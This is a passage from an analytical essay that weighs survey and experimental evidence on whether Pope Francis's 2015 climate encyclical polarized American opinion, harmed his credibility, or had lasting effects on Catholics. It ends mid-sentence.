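Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical differed from those who had not by about as much as other conservatives did, since the figures in the last row are close to zero and not significant. This is less surprising given that Catholics were already divided by party. Before the release, 62% of Catholic Democrats but only 24% of Catholic Republicans thought human activity was changing the climate.

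### How the same pattern could arise with no persuasion

Suppose the public consists of 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives. In each group, 400 people are committed partisans who follow political news closely and 600 are casual ones who don't. Among liberals, 90% of committed partisans and 60% of casual ones are concerned about climate change. Among conservatives, 20% of committed partisans and 50% of casual ones are concerned.

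The pope then publishes an encyclical that changes nobody's mind. Half of the committed partisans and 15% of the casual ones hear about it, which comes to 29% of the public, as in the real survey.

| | Committed | Casual | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals who heard | 200 | 90 | 80.7% |
| Liberals who did not hear | 200 | 510 | 68.5% |
| Conservatives who heard | 200 | 90 | 29.3% |
| Conservatives who did not hear | 200 | 510 | 41.5% |

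For instance, among the 290 liberals who heard about the encyclical, 90% of the 200 committed partisans and 60% of the 90 casual ones are concerned. That makes 180 + 54 = 234 concerned liberals, or 80.7% of the 290.

In a survey of this public, liberals who had heard of the encyclical would be 12 points more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who had heard of it would be 12 points less concerned than other conservatives. The gap between left and right would be 51 points among those who had heard of it and 27 points among those who had not. This would look like a backlash of about the size the real survey suggests, even though the encyclical had no effect on anyone. The difference would come entirely from selection, because the people who heard of the encyclical already differed from those who did not.

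The assumption that committed conservatives are the most skeptical seems realistic. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much political news conservatives take in is perhaps the strongest predictor of their skepticism about climate change. It has no influence on their doubts about evolution, so distrust of science among attentive conservatives doesn't fully explain the pattern. The conservatives most likely to hear about the encyclical in June 2015 were probably those who already doubted warming most.

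The statistical adjustments would have removed some of this selection. But the news measures recorded only whether someone had used each type of outlet in the past week, so a person who saw ten minutes of Fox News would score the same as one who watched it every evening. The adjustments therefore could not fully separate committed partisans from casual ones.

### What the second interviews showed

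People with more extreme views might have been more likely to hear about the encyclical. To check this, Li and colleagues looked at 602 people who gave interviews both before and after its release. Of these, 175 learned about the encyclical between their two interviews, and 270 still had not heard of it by the second.

This is a much better test. In the example above, the liberals and conservatives who heard the news would give the same answers in both interviews, because they were already far apart. If the news had driven liberals and conservatives apart, those among the 175 should have moved further apart than those among the 270.

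People did not become significantly more polarized. The interaction between awareness of the encyclical and political leaning on the climate index was small and fell just short of statistical significance. People's earlier concern strongly predicted their later concern, with a coefficient of .70.

The coefficient of .70 is roughly what one would expect even if nobody had changed their mind, so it does not imply that opinion changed much. Survey answers are noisy, and the three questions in the index agreed with each other only moderately well (their internal consistency was .74, where 1 would be perfect).

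But the second interviews can't rule out a smaller effect. One group had 175 people and the other had 270, and earlier answers explained about half of the variation in later ones. That gives a margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations for someone one standard deviation to the right of average, or 7 points on the yes-or-no scale used above. The interviews would probably have shown a clear effect if the encyclical had caused the whole 12-point difference, but they could easily have missed an effect of 5 or 6 points. The true margin is probably wider, since the people who agreed to a second interview were not representative of the public. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the causal effects may have been too small for them to detect.

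One result did hold up in the second interviews. Conservatives who learned of the encyclical tended to lower their opinion of the pope's credibility on climate change. Their opinion of him changed, not how much they worried about the climate, and the word "backfired" doesn't distinguish between the two. The Annenberg Public Policy Center press release also quoted the word without mentioning the second interviews, so journalists who relied on it would not have known that those interviews, the best test of the claim, did not support it.

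### The replies to the pope

Even if some conservatives did become less concerned, they may have been reacting to the pope's critics rather than to the pope. Leaders of both American parties had disagreed with popes before but had rarely attacked one in public. In 2015 several prominent Republicans, including Catholics, did so, starting before the encyclical was published.

Jeb Bush, a Catholic candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, said he did not get his economic policy from the pope and that religion should be more about "making us better as people" than about politics. Rick Santorum, a Catholic and former senator, said the Church had "gotten it wrong a few times on science" and would do better to leave science to scientists. The columnist Peggy Noonan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the pope "acts on unsettled science." Rush Limbaugh and other conservative radio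 hosts took the pope's criticism of unfettered capitalism as sympathy for Marxism.

Bush and Santorum argued that climate change was a scientific or economic question and so fell outside the pope's authority on faith and morals, which they did not dispute. This argument let conservative Catholics who were torn between their politics and the pope disagree with Francis about the climate and still think of themselves as loyal to the Church. It also targeted the factual channel in particular, and would have been harder to make if Francis had kept to moral claims.

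Many people probably heard the criticism and the news together. The earliest report on the planned encyclical that Li and colleagues cite is a June 7 MSNBC article whose headline had Santorum suggesting that people turn to him, not the pope, on climate change. Anyone who learned of the encyclical that way heard the criticism first. The survey asked only whether people had heard of the encyclical, so it can't separate the effect of what Francis wrote from that of the argument about it.

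Such counter-cues probably matter on this subject. According to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), political elites are often responsible when attitudes harden and diverge. Tesler found in comparisons across periods, comparisons across countries, and an experiment that opinion about global warming depended strongly on how many ideological cues people received.

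Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republican voters were reacting against Democratic leaders as well as following Republican ones. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly back to 1986, and used software to track news coverage over the same period. Skepticism, including among Republicans, was associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. To get better evidence about cause, they also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited online.

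The association over time is not conclusive. Democrats probably talked about climate change most when they were trying to pass laws about it, which is also when opponents of those laws would have campaigned hardest. Still, the experiment makes the argument more credible, and it fits the finding that people support a policy less when a party they oppose endorses it.

This is harder to apply to a pope. Francis was not a Democrat, and Republicans generally agreed with him on abortion, euthanasia and same-sex marriage. But Democrats and environmental groups welcomed the encyclical, and the *New York Times* praised it in an editorial. Republicans who saw that coverage might have reacted against the people praising the pope. If Merkley and Stecula are right, praise from these allies could have hurt the encyclical among Republicans as much as criticism did.

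### How often do experiments find backlash?

Experiments can show whether a message itself pushes people away, and most find that it doesn't. Besides their gun control experiment, Guess and Coppock ran one on the minimum wage with 1,169 people and one on the death penalty with 686 (the counts come from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which leaves their conclusions unchanged). In the minimum wage experiment, some people watched two videos in favor of an increase and others watched one video on each side. Among the people who had been least favorable to an increase, those who watched two videos in favor ended up about 0.8 of a point more supportive on a 7-point scale.

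In the death penalty experiment, people read two invented research reports on whether executions deter crime. Reading two reports that found a deterrent effect, rather than two that found none, raised belief in deterrence by about one point out of 7 among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. The reports used as evidence against deterrence actually showed crime rising. Across all three experiments, 23 of Guess and Coppock's 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence people had seen.

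Coppock and two colleagues repeated the flat tax experiment with 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers, who might be expected to resist persuasion more. Reading Rand Paul's op-ed moved Republicans in this group 0.52 of a point toward his proposal and Democrats 0.29. The shift among Democrats could be due to chance, but it is no sign of backlash.

Coppock thinks theories of backlash confuse disliking a message with being unmoved by it. People often dislike arguments against their own side and think badly of whoever makes them, but still shift a little toward those arguments. This fits the second interviews from 2015 fairly well, since conservatives rated the pope lower without clearly changing their views on the climate.

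The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment on climate change. In March 2014, Zhou (2016) randomly assigned 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents to nine groups. Eight groups read a paragraph in which a fictional politician, either a Republican or a Democrat, called for action on climate change and linked the issue to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters. The ninth, a control group, read one sentence asking them to think about climate change as a political issue.

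All eight paragraphs failed to persuade. Overall, people who read one were more opposed to government action, less willing to act themselves and more certain of their views than the control group. These effects were two to three times as large among the third of participants most interested in politics, while the paragraphs seemed to make little difference to the least interested. The paragraphs were no more persuasive when the politician was a Republican.

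The evidence is weaker than eight failures out of eight would suggest, although this does look like what is supposed to have happened in 2015. Zhou compared all eight groups with the same control group, which had only about 53 people if the groups were about equal in size. If those people happened to be unusually favorable to climate action, all eight paragraphs would seem to backfire. The strongest result, for people with a high interest in politics, would depend on a control group of about 18.

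Zhou also cited a 2010 finding by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler that correcting false beliefs can strengthen them. That finding has not held up well. Guess and Coppock report that when Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of the experiment on different issues, they found a backfire in only one. There are exceptions. In one experiment, correcting a myth about vaccines made people already wary of vaccination less willing to vaccinate, and a second experiment reproduced the result. Coppock accepts that backlash has probably occurred but calls it "definitely not the norm."

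Still, Zhou's result shouldn't be dismissed as a fluke. His paragraphs were closer to the encyclical than anything in the other experiments, because in each one a public figure called for action on an issue that already divided the parties. Guess and Coppock mostly gave people evidence, so their experiments are a weaker guide to how conservatives react when they hear that the pope has sided with environmentalists.

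Schuldt's experiment with the photograph of Francis is also slight evidence against a backlash. Seeing the photograph made Republicans more likely to call climate change a moral issue. If they had come to associate the pope with their political opponents, it should have made them less likely to do so.

### How much of the 2015 difference was backlash?

Selection probably explains at least half of the difference between people who had heard of the encyclical and people who had not. We would expect a large difference even if the encyclical had no effect. When the researchers followed people who learned about it between interviews, most of the pattern seems to have disappeared.

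The rest may be real polarization. Suppose that the news moved conservatives who heard it down by 6 points and liberals who heard it up by 6, which is about as much as the second interviews could easily have missed. Since 29% of the public had heard, concern would have fallen among conservatives as a whole by

0.29 × 6 ≈ 1.7 points

and risen among liberals by the same amount. The gap between them would have grown by about 3.5 points, and average concern would not have changed. This is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess, and the true figure could well be zero.

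Any backlash caused by the pope's own message would be even smaller, because Bush, Santorum and the radio hosts would have caused some of any fall among conservatives. The survey did not record which of them people had heard, so nobody can say how much. Other evidence from 2015 also counts against a large backlash. Belief in global warming rose most among evangelical Christians, who are mostly conservative, and support for action rose slightly among weekly Mass-goers.

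There is strong evidence that people who had heard of the encyclical were more divided than people who had not. There is much weaker evidence that this division was a response to the pope, at least for concern about the climate. In their review of the research, however, Landrum and Vasquez write of "strong evidence" that Americans of different politics responded differently to him.

These findings cover only the first two weeks after the encyclical's release. The last interviews took place on July 2, when the argument over it was still fresh. Li and colleagues suggest that opinion may have moved later in the year as coverage became less contentious.

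## Does the response depend on what people think of the messenger?

Conservatives who heard about the encyclical seem to have changed their minds about Pope Francis more than about the climate. People who dislike a message can respond by trusting the speaker less. If they do, a leader's reputation affects whether people accept a statement, and the statement also affects the reputation.

### Changing a belief or doubting the speaker

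A Republican Catholic who admires the pope but thinks that people exaggerate global warming may learn that he disagrees with her. She can then become more worried about warming, or she can decide that he doesn't know much about it. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* treats doubting him as a way to relieve the cross-pressure. This is easy for her because she only has to doubt him on this one subject and can still follow him on abortion or prayer.

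Even people with no group loyalties might judge a messenger partly by whether it agrees with what they already believe. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) points to economic models in which people do this when they are unsure how good a source is.

Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance that global warming is a serious threat and a 30% chance that the pope is a reliable judge of it. A reliable pope would warn about warming only if the threat were real. An unreliable pope would have a 50% chance of warning about it whether or not the threat were real.

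The pope then issues a warning. Before he spoke, the chance that he was reliable and the threat was real was 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. The chance that he was unreliable and would warn anyway was 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35. The skeptic should now put the chance that he is reliable at

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.35) ≈ 15%

and the chance that the threat is serious at

(0.06 + 0.35 × 0.20) / (0.06 + 0.35) ≈ 32%

The table compares her with someone who trusted the pope equally but already thought there was an 80% chance that the threat was serious.

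| | Warming is a serious threat | The pope is reliable on warming |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic, before the warning | 20% | 30% |
| Skeptic, after | 32% | 15% |
| Believer, before the warning | 80% | 30% |
| Believer, after | 88% | 41% |

Both end up more worried, but their opinions of the pope move in opposite directions. So the pope may have persuaded some conservatives a little even if his credibility among them fell, and that fall isn't evidence of backlash on the climate. But the skeptic now trusts him half as much on this subject and will probably give his next warning less weight.

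### What the encyclical did to the pope's credibility

Asheley Landrum and colleagues studied the pope's credibility on climate change in a 2017 article in the journal *Cognition*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center summarizes the article in *Pope's Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals*. Among the 602 people interviewed twice, knowing about the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious they thought climate change was.

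Landrum's team did find an indirect effect. People who knew about the encyclical tended to find Francis more credible on climate change, and people who found him more credible were more likely to accept what he said about it. Liberals accounted for most of the rise in credibility.

An indirect effect like this is the product of two links. Suppose that hearing of the encyclical raised liberals' rating of the pope by 0.4 of a point, and that each extra point of credibility added 0.1 of a point of concern. Liberals' concern would rise by

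0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 of a point

If the same news lowered conservatives' rating of the messenger by 0.2 of a point, their concern would fall by 0.02. (I made up these numbers.) Indirect effects are often small because only a fraction of the change in rating carries over to concern, and they can partly cancel out across the public when groups react in opposite directions.

*Pope Francis and Climate Change Cognition* (2017) found that Catholics gave Francis high credibility whether or not they knew about his encyclical. Non-Catholics who knew about it found him more credible on harm to the poor than those who didn't. He may therefore have gained some credibility among non-Catholics, where he had more room to gain it.

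It's less clear what happened among conservatives. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Study of Pope's Climate Message Featured by Nature Climate Change* describes them as less likely to see the pope as more credible, which could mean that their opinion of him stayed the same. Nan Li's team found that conservatives' opinion of him tended to fall, but they studied the same 602 people, so the two studies are closer to two readings of one survey than to independent confirmations.

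The editor of *Cognition* called the article "a methodological breakthrough," which seems too generous. The researchers did not assign credibility at random, so people who became more worried about the climate for other reasons may then have found the pope more credible. The survey also asked how credible Francis was when he spoke about "moral obligations to address climate change." Someone who thinks global warming is a hoax can hardly rate him highly on that, however much she trusts him. The rating therefore partly measures people's views on the climate, so it would tend to track their concern even if the pope's credibility had no effect on that concern.

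Landrum and her colleague Robert Lull later offered an explanation based more on the message than the messenger. They argued that the encyclical appealed to liberals' moral values and neglected those of conservatives, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. If so, Francis might have done better among conservatives with a different text. The best way to separate the two explanations is to keep the message roughly the same and change who delivers it.

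### Similar messages with and without the pope

*Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division, and the Impact of Pope Francis* (Buckley, 2020) describes a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,400 Catholic voters in late 2015. Some read an environmental message attributed to Francis, and others read a similar message attributed to unnamed environmental leaders, before answering three questions about climate change.

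| View of climate change | Message from unnamed leaders | Message from Francis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is causing it | 57.8% | 62.7% | +4.9 points |
| It is a moral issue (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 4.29 | +0.16 |
| The US government should do more (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.68 | +0.08 |

Only the difference on the moral question is statistically significant. Francis's name made Catholics slightly more likely to see climate change as a moral issue, even though most already did, and had little if any effect on what they wanted the government to do. None of the questions measured concern.

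These figures measure only how much the pope's name added to an environmental message. Because everyone read such a message, the figures can't isolate the effect of the message itself. They also leave out any change in opinion the encyclical had already caused.

The effect was clearest among non-Hispanic Catholics. In this group, 58.3% agreed that human activity is to blame with Francis's name and 51.1% without it, and the average on the moral question was 0.19 higher with his name. Among the 363 Hispanic Catholics, 72% blamed human activity in both groups, and there was no significant difference on any question.

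Conservative Catholics responded about as much as liberal ones, and weekly churchgoers about as much as other Catholics. This is some evidence against the idea that Francis could not influence conservatives. It is also some evidence against the hope that he could bring Catholics together, because a message that moves both sides equally does not narrow the gap between them.

The sharpest divide was between Catholics who thought Francis was leading the Church in the right direction and those who thought he was on the wrong track. Among people who read the message from Francis, the odds of blaming human activity for climate change were about 6.6 times as high for those who approved of his leadership as for those who disapproved, after adjustment for ideology, views on abortion, churchgoing and other differences. Among people who read the message from unnamed leaders, approvers' odds were only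 about 1.7 times as high, and that difference could be due to chance. The pattern was similar but weaker for support for government action.

These results suggest that the pope's name reduced belief in a human cause among people who disapprove of him. If it had not affected them, the large gap would have come entirely from a shift among approvers, and belief would have risen by far more than 5 points overall. The simple model above cannot explain a fall, because in that model a warning from an unreliable pope has no effect. People would move away from his view only if they thought he was more likely to warn about false threats than real ones, or if they wanted to distance themselves from him.

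This is better evidence of backlash than the 2015 telephone survey, because Buckley assigned the messages at random. But disapprovers made up less than a fifth of the sample, or roughly 130 people for each version of the message, so the size of the fall is very uncertain. Disapprovers were also more likely to be Republican and conservative, but their politics probably doesn't fully explain the result, because conservatives as a whole responded about as well as liberals.

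Approval of Pope Francis made almost no difference to how people responded on the moral question. This may be because someone who distrusts him can agree that climate change is a moral issue and still reject his account of the science and the policies he wants.

The result also complicates the claim that Francis influenced policy views only by changing factual beliefs. In Buckley's experiment, the pope's message changed moral views on average, including among people who disliked him, but support for government action barely increased.

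People's views about the proper role of religious leaders may matter too. Among Catholics who opposed abortion, Buckley found that those who thought religious leaders should speak out on social and political questions responded to Francis's name on all three measures, though only weakly on government action. Those who wanted religious leaders to keep out of politics showed no significant response on any of them.

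### Other experiments with the pope's name

An experiment at Penn State found a different pattern. In *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, Myrick and Comfort (2019) randomly assigned 415 people to read one of four news stories, which covered either climate change or poverty and either featured the pope or didn't. Catholic Democrats supported climate policy more when the story featured him. Catholic independents supported it less when he appeared, whether the story was about climate change or poverty. Independents in general also had more negative attitudes and were less willing to act when the story featured him.

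We shouldn't put much weight on the results for Catholics, because the study included so few of them. Penn State's *Public religious figures draw attention to issues, but response hard to predict* reports that Myrick and Comfort recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and that 15.4% were Catholic and 20% were independents. That is about 64 Catholics. If their politics resembled the rest of the sample, only about 13 were independents, six or seven of whom read about the pope. Even the comparison among Catholic Democrats would involve about 16 people in each group.

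The result for all independents rests on about 83 people, so it is more credible but still weak. It is also odd that the reported harm was among independents, since Republicans should react worst if people reject the pope's climate message because of their party.

Myrick and Comfort suggest another possible reason in *The Pope May Not Be Enough* (2020). They gave 406 people climate messages from either Francis or the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a large scientific society. Support for climate policy depended partly on the combination of people's populist beliefs and whether they saw the messenger as part of the elite. A pope who tells people to change how they live may annoy some of them for reasons mostly unrelated to their political party.

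Italy is a useful comparison because most Italians are Catholic and climate change divides the parties much less there. *Pope Francis, climate message, and meat tax* (Mrchkovska, Dolšak and Prakash, 2023) reports a January 2022 experiment in which 1,200 Italians were shown a made-up newspaper article about the environmental effects of meat. The article contained a moral message attributed to Francis, to a philosophy professor or to no one, with 400 people in each group. The researchers then asked whether people would give €20 to an organization campaigning for a tax on meat.

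Neither messenger changed people's willingness to donate to a campaign to tax meat, even when the messenger was the pope and the readers were Catholic. Highly religious people were more willing to donate in all three groups, but slightly less so when the message came from Francis. Party loyalty is unlikely to explain that in Italy. However, the experiment was a demanding test, since being willing to donate to such a campaign goes well beyond being concerned about the climate. People may also react differently to a pope who appears to back a particular tax than to one who warns about a danger.

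### What speaking out cost Francis

Francis's popularity in the United States fell sharply around the time of the encyclical and then mostly recovered. The table combines figures from Swift's *Pope Francis' Favorable Rating Drops in U.S.* (2015) and Gallup's *Americans' Favorable Ratings of Pope Up After U.S. Visit* (2015).

| View of Pope Francis | February 2014 | July 2015 | October 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
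| Favorable, all Americans | 76% | 59% | 70% |
| Unfavorable, all Americans | 9% | 16% | 16% |
| No opinion or never heard of him | 16% | 25% | 14% |
| Favorable, conservatives | 72% | 45% | 63% |
| Favorable, Catholics | 89% | 71% | 87% |

Francis's rating among conservatives was down 27 points a few weeks after the encyclical, but the encyclical may not have caused the fall. Gallup had last asked the question 17 months earlier, and Francis had also annoyed conservatives by criticizing "the idolatry of money" and income inequality. His rating also fell among liberals, who should have welcomed the encyclical, from 82% to 68%, according to Talking Points Memo's *Gallup* (2015).

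Much of the fall in Pope Francis's favorable rating came from people no longer having an opinion of him. The rating dropped by 17 points, while the share with no opinion rose by 9 points and the share with an unfavorable opinion rose by 7. Gallup suggests that many Americans may have forgotten about him after the enthusiastic publicity of 2013.

The recovery is more informative because it followed Francis's September visit to the United States. His favorable rating among conservatives rose by 18 points, to within 9 points of its early 2014 level. If his political statements had permanently ruined his reputation among conservatives, the added attention should have lowered his rating further.

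About 7% of Americans seem to have moved from liking him or having no opinion to disliking him. His unfavorable rating did not fall after the visit, so some of the damage may have lasted. His statements on climate change may have contributed, but Gallup also mentions immigration, and the polls can't separate the two.

Catholic Republicans as a group did not turn against Pope Francis. In a 2015 survey by PRRI, a polling organization that studies religion, 90% of them viewed him favorably, compared with 95% of Catholic Democrats and 85% of Catholic independents (PRRI, *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics*). The 5-point gap between the parties is very small by American standards.

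The gap became more noticeable later in Francis's papacy, when Catholic Democrats liked him somewhat more than Catholic Republicans did, though majorities of Catholics in both parties view his successor, Leo, positively (Pew Research Center, 2026). Francis spoke on many contentious subjects, so the encyclical may have contributed little to the gap. Repeated political disputes could still lower a pope's general standing, even though a single dispute does not.

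### What an endorsement cost the journal *Nature*

We can't tell from Francis's ratings how much any one statement hurt his standing. Measuring that requires an experiment, and the best one concerns a secular authority, the scientific journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump in the 2020 election. In July and August 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and randomly assigned half to read about the endorsement and half to read about the journal's new visual design.

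Trump supporters who read about the endorsement had much less trust in *Nature*. Their belief that it was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and their belief that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. These are very large effects for a short message. Biden supporters' belief that the journal was well informed rose by only 0.11, and their belief that it was unbiased did not clearly change. If the public were evenly split between the two camps, belief that *Nature* was well informed would fall on average by

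(0.85 − 0.11) / 2 = 0.37 standard deviations

Participants could also request articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had not read about the endorsement requested *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had. The endorsement made some Trump supporters less likely to request health information during a pandemic, which suggests they weren't just expressing annoyance in a survey.

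The journal's endorsement had no clear effect on whether people thought Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic better, or on which of them they thought made better use of science.

Among Trump supporters, the effect was two to three times as large for those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as for those who were sure it had happened. We would expect this if people were learning something new about the journal, because a reminder of its politics should have affected both groups about equally. But Zhang questioned people only once, so we don't know how long the distrust lasted.

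Zhang contrasts the result with an earlier experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who advocated climate policies lost little or no credibility. A papal encyclical on climate change is milder than endorsing a candidate and closer to that kind of advocacy. Zhang's result suggests that Francis would have lost much more credibility if he had told Americans how to vote.

How partisan a speaker seems also matters when the message is practical advice. *Endorsements vs. information* describes an October 2020 experiment in which Trump's endorsement of a COVID vaccine reduced people's intention to get vaccinated by 9 points on average and divided the parties. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, a government infectious disease expert, raised it by 5.5 points, and its effect did not clearly differ between the parties. Fauci had medical expertise as well as some distance from party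 politics, whereas a pope speaking about climate change or AI has at most that distance.

### Losing trust on one subject or in general

A leader can lose trust on one subject without losing general standing. A Catholic who decides that the pope is wrong about the climate may still listen to him on poverty or war, but one who comes to see him as a politician rather than a religious leader may discount everything he says.

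Most of the evidence from 2015 suggests that conservatives doubted Francis on climate change rather than in general. They tended to rate him lower on the subject after hearing of the encyclical, but nearly all Catholic Republicans still liked him. Bush and Santorum encouraged this distinction by arguing that climate change fell outside his authority. Their argument protected his reputation but weakened his message on climate change.

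*Nature* had no such protection, because most people have no reason to trust it on anything but science. Trump supporters who doubted its scientific judgment had nothing else to respect it for. Some of the distrust also spread to American scientists in general, who had no say in the endorsement. Trump supporters' belief that scientists are well informed fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and their belief that scientists are unbiased fell by 0.16, roughly 15% to 25% of the corresponding loss for *Nature* itself. People might similarly lose trust in priests and bishops when a pope takes an unpopular political position, although nobody seems to have measured this.

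Distrust of the journal did not clearly change what people believed about the climate. Zhang showed participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement were about as likely to believe the statement as those who didn't.

How much trust a messenger loses by speaking out may also depend on what people expected. Most Americans already know that popes take positions on moral and political questions, so they learn little about a pope from another statement. A religious leader or scientist who has always avoided politics could lose more trust by taking a position for the first time, if people respond as they did to *Nature*.

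## How long did the effects last, and did the clergy repeat the message?

Landrum and Vasquez thought the rise in concern in 2015 might have been temporary, but nobody seems to have followed the same people long enough to measure how quickly it faded. The available surveys each sampled different people, mostly seven or eight years later. They can show whether Catholics ended up more concerned than other Americans, but not when any effect of the encyclical wore off.

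### Catholic opinion since 2015

By 2022, Catholics' views on climate change were almost identical to everyone else's. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center's *The pope is concerned about climate change* with Scanlon's figures on the general public's 2023 views about the cause of warming.

| View of climate change | Catholics | All US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very serious problem (2022) | 57% | 57% |
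| The same, Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 82% | 83% |
| The same, Republicans and those who lean Republican | 25% | 25% |
| Earth is warming mostly because of human activity (2023) | 44% | 46% |
| Earth is warming mostly because of natural patterns (2023) | 29% | 26% |
| No solid evidence of warming (2023) | 13% | 14% |

Party made an enormous difference, but being Catholic made almost none. In the October 2015 panel, Catholics were 8 points more likely than the public as a whole to think global warming was happening. If they had kept a lead like that, we would expect to see some trace of it here. Either the lead disappeared or it was partly due to chance in a small sample.

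Catholics were also no more likely in 2023 than before the encyclical to believe that humans cause global warming. Patheos' *Pew survey* (2015), published two days before the encyclical's release, reported that 47% of Catholics in a Pew survey blamed human activity. In 2023, 44% did. The fall is too small to mean much, especially if Pew changed its methods or wording between the surveys.

Comparing results from different pollsters is even riskier. PRRI's *The Faith Factor in Climate Change* (2023) found that 56% of white Catholics and 76% of Hispanic Catholics blamed human activity, in the same year that Pew found 44% among all Catholics. *American Catholics' Views on Climate Justice* (Kramarek, Gaunt and colleagues, 2024) put the share at 66% in December 2023. Its survey asked people whether they agreed with a statement, which tends to produce more agreement than asking them to choose between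 explanations. Comparing that 66% with Pew's 2015 figure would suggest a 19-point rise that probably didn't happen.

PRRI has the most useful comparison over time, because it asked in both 2014 and 2023 whether climate change was a crisis. Catholics' answers did not change significantly. In 2023, 20% of white Catholics and 31% of Hispanic Catholics called it a crisis. From 2014 to 2023, the share rose from 33% to 43% among people with no religion and fell from 13% to 8% among white evangelicals. Without Francis, white Catholics might have moved in the same direction as white evangelicals, but the survey can't show that.

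One religious belief that did change was that God would not allow humans to destroy the earth. Between 2014 and 2023, agreement fell from 38% to 24% among white Catholics and from 61% to 44% among Hispanic Catholics. It also fell by 14 points among white mainline Protestants, so the decline among Catholics is weak evidence of Francis's influence.

Concern about global warming has risen somewhat in the United States as a whole. Leiserowitz and Maibach found in November 2025 that 72% of Americans thought global warming was happening, compared with 67% in October 2015. In *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal report that the "Alarmed," the most worried of six groups, grew from 15% of the public in 2014 to 26% in 2024. Views on policy changed less. Pew Research Center's *Religion and views on the environment* (2025) reports that 60% of Americans thought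 in 2023-24 that stricter environmental regulations were worth the cost, compared with 57% in 2014 and 61% in 2007.

These are national figures, and a decade of other climate news could easily account for the changes. The newest figures for Catholics appear to date from the winter of 2023-24. Martín and Indelicato (2026) still had to use Pew's data from April 2022 in *A fuzzy clustering approach to understanding religious and socioeconomic determinants*, a study of religion and environmental regulation published in August.

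### Why one statement fades

Experiments give some idea of how quickly the encyclical's effect should have faded. Suppose that hearing about the encyclical raised someone's concern by 5 points and that this effect halved every ten days, which is the slower end of Coppock's estimate. After a month it would be

5 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.6 of a point

By this estimate, no measurable effect would have remained 15 weeks later, on September 30, when the second wave of the 2015 panel began. Real effects probably don't fade so steadily, since whatever lasts beyond the first few weeks may be what people have taken in. But if the estimate is even roughly right, any effect the pope had on the October answers came mostly from what people heard later in the summer or during his visit.

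One climate experiment followed people for much longer. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* reports that people who received what the researchers called "hard information" became about 5 to 6 points more likely to believe that climate change was underway. Their support for policy did not change. Six months later, the researchers asked the same questions without giving the information again. The differences were still in the same direction, but only the difference in how likely people thought temperatures were to increase was statistically significant. The follow-up may have missed a small lasting effect.

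Other evidence is more encouraging for anyone hoping to change opinion for good. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* describes three sets of climate advertisements whose effects researchers measured 6, 80, 154 and 229 days after launch. Two of the three had effects at all four points. In one, the odds of holding an accurate belief about the speed of climate change were about 2.25 times as high among people in the treatment group. If half of the comparison group held that belief, about 69% of the treatment group would. (The researchers blame the third set's failure on a badly worded question.)

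An effect that large after seven months is surprising, and these were quasi-experiments, which are weaker evidence of cause than randomized experiments. People also saw the ads repeatedly. The researchers counted the days from the launch of the ads, so some people may have seen one fairly recently when they answered. In that case, the result reflects repeated exposure and is little evidence of how long the effect of a single message lasts.

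The arithmetic of repetition is striking. If a 5-point effect halves every ten days and someone hears an equally persuasive message every ten days, the effects build up toward

5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 points

If the same person hears the message only once every three months, each effect has almost disappeared before the next begins. Even this overstates the value of repetition, because it assumes every sermon is equally persuasive, and the tenth on a subject is unlikely to persuade as much as the first. Still, it shows why it matters so much whether anyone keeps repeating the message.

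After the summer of 2015, few Americans were paying close attention to the pope on climate change. AP-NORC Center (2016) polled Americans in mid-October 2015, three weeks after Francis's visit, and found that 57% had paid little or no attention to the coverage and only 14% had followed it closely. About a third knew the encyclical existed, roughly the same as in July, and half of Catholics still had not heard of it. Opinions on whether global warming was happening and whether humans were causing it had also changed little since July.

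Meanwhile, Pope Francis's critics kept attacking him. Inside Climate News' *Religious Leaders May Be Key to Breaking Climate Action Gridlock, Poll Suggests* reports that Fox News pundits called him "the most dangerous person on the planet" in 2015. Five years later, when he urged Joe Biden to act on climate change, writers at Breitbart, a conservative news site, labeled him the "woke pope." The experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand suggests that counter-cues have a separate effect in the opposite direction. If so, people who hear from the pope occasionally and from their party constantly should drift back toward their party.

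### How often did Catholics hear it in church?

The Catholic Church has an unusual advantage here, because it has a priest in every parish who could repeat the pope's message. Few seem to have done so in the first month. AP-NORC Center's *Speaking Out on Global Warming* (2015) describes a poll from July 17 to 19, 2015, in which 40% of Catholics and 31% of all adults had heard of the encyclical. According to Associated Press' *AP poll* (2015), only 23% of the Catholics who knew about it had heard about it at Mass. The share of all Catholics who had heard about it at Mass was therefore

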